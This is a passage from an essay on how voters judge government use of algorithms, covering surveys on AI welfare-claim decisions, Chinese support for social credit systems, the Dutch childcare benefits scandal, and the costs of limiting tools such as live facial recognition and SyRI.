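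Voters who want to be fair may still misjudge how the people affected feel. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes three surveys in which more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain chose who should decide a welfare claim. A human decision might take perhaps eight weeks, while an AI decision would be faster but carry a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongly rejecting the claim. About 20% of the American sample received benefits, and the British sample was split evenly between recipients and non-recipients of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes.

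Benefit recipients were significantly more reluctant to accept the AI. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at judging the other group's views. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical and concerned decisions on claims rather than fraud investigations, where the gap could differ.

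Support for China's social credit systems follows a similar pattern. These government and commercial schemes reward or punish people and companies for their conduct. Kostka (2019) surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users and found that 80% approved and 1% disapproved. Approval was strongest among richer, better-educated and urban people, who may expect to benefit from the systems. Only about 7% of respondents said they were part of a government-run scheme, so most had little experience of being scored by the state.

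Some respondents may have hidden their disapproval. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) used list experiments in China and estimated that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points. If support for social credit were overstated by the same amount, a little over half of Kostka's respondents would still approve. Some of that support may also depend on ignorance. In an experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), telling Chinese university students how the state could use social credit for repression significantly reduced their support.

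Majorities sometimes respond to harm done to other people. Most Dutch voters had never been falsely accused over childcare benefits, but the scandal still brought down the government. This happened many years after the harsh treatment began, and only after journalists and members of parliament had drawn attention to the victims.

### What limits cost

A limit can do harm if it blocks a tool that works. In the invented town, the cap cuts false positives by 8,550 but leaves 450 more real cases undetected. A ban on all child protection scores would have blocked Colorado's, which seems to have reduced injuries to children. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts among more than three million faces. Officers would have found some of those suspects anyway, but probably not all.

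Blocking SyRI probably did much less harm. According to AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*, only two of five planned projects went ahead in SyRI's first five years, and the newspaper De Volkskrant reported in 2019 that neither had found new fraud. The Glukhin ruling did not require police to give up any protection against violence, because Glukhin had threatened nobody.

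How much protection people lose also depends on the kind of limit. If a tool works, a rule that requires a randomised trial before wider use lets half of the cases benefit immediately, while a ban lets none benefit until a legislature repeals it. Some limits may even reduce harm, because people cooperate more with an agency they trust, as in Dragu and Polborn's model.

Legislators who want to keep a limit will still face pressure to drop it after a child it left unprotected is harmed, because they can't point to specific families that the limit spared.
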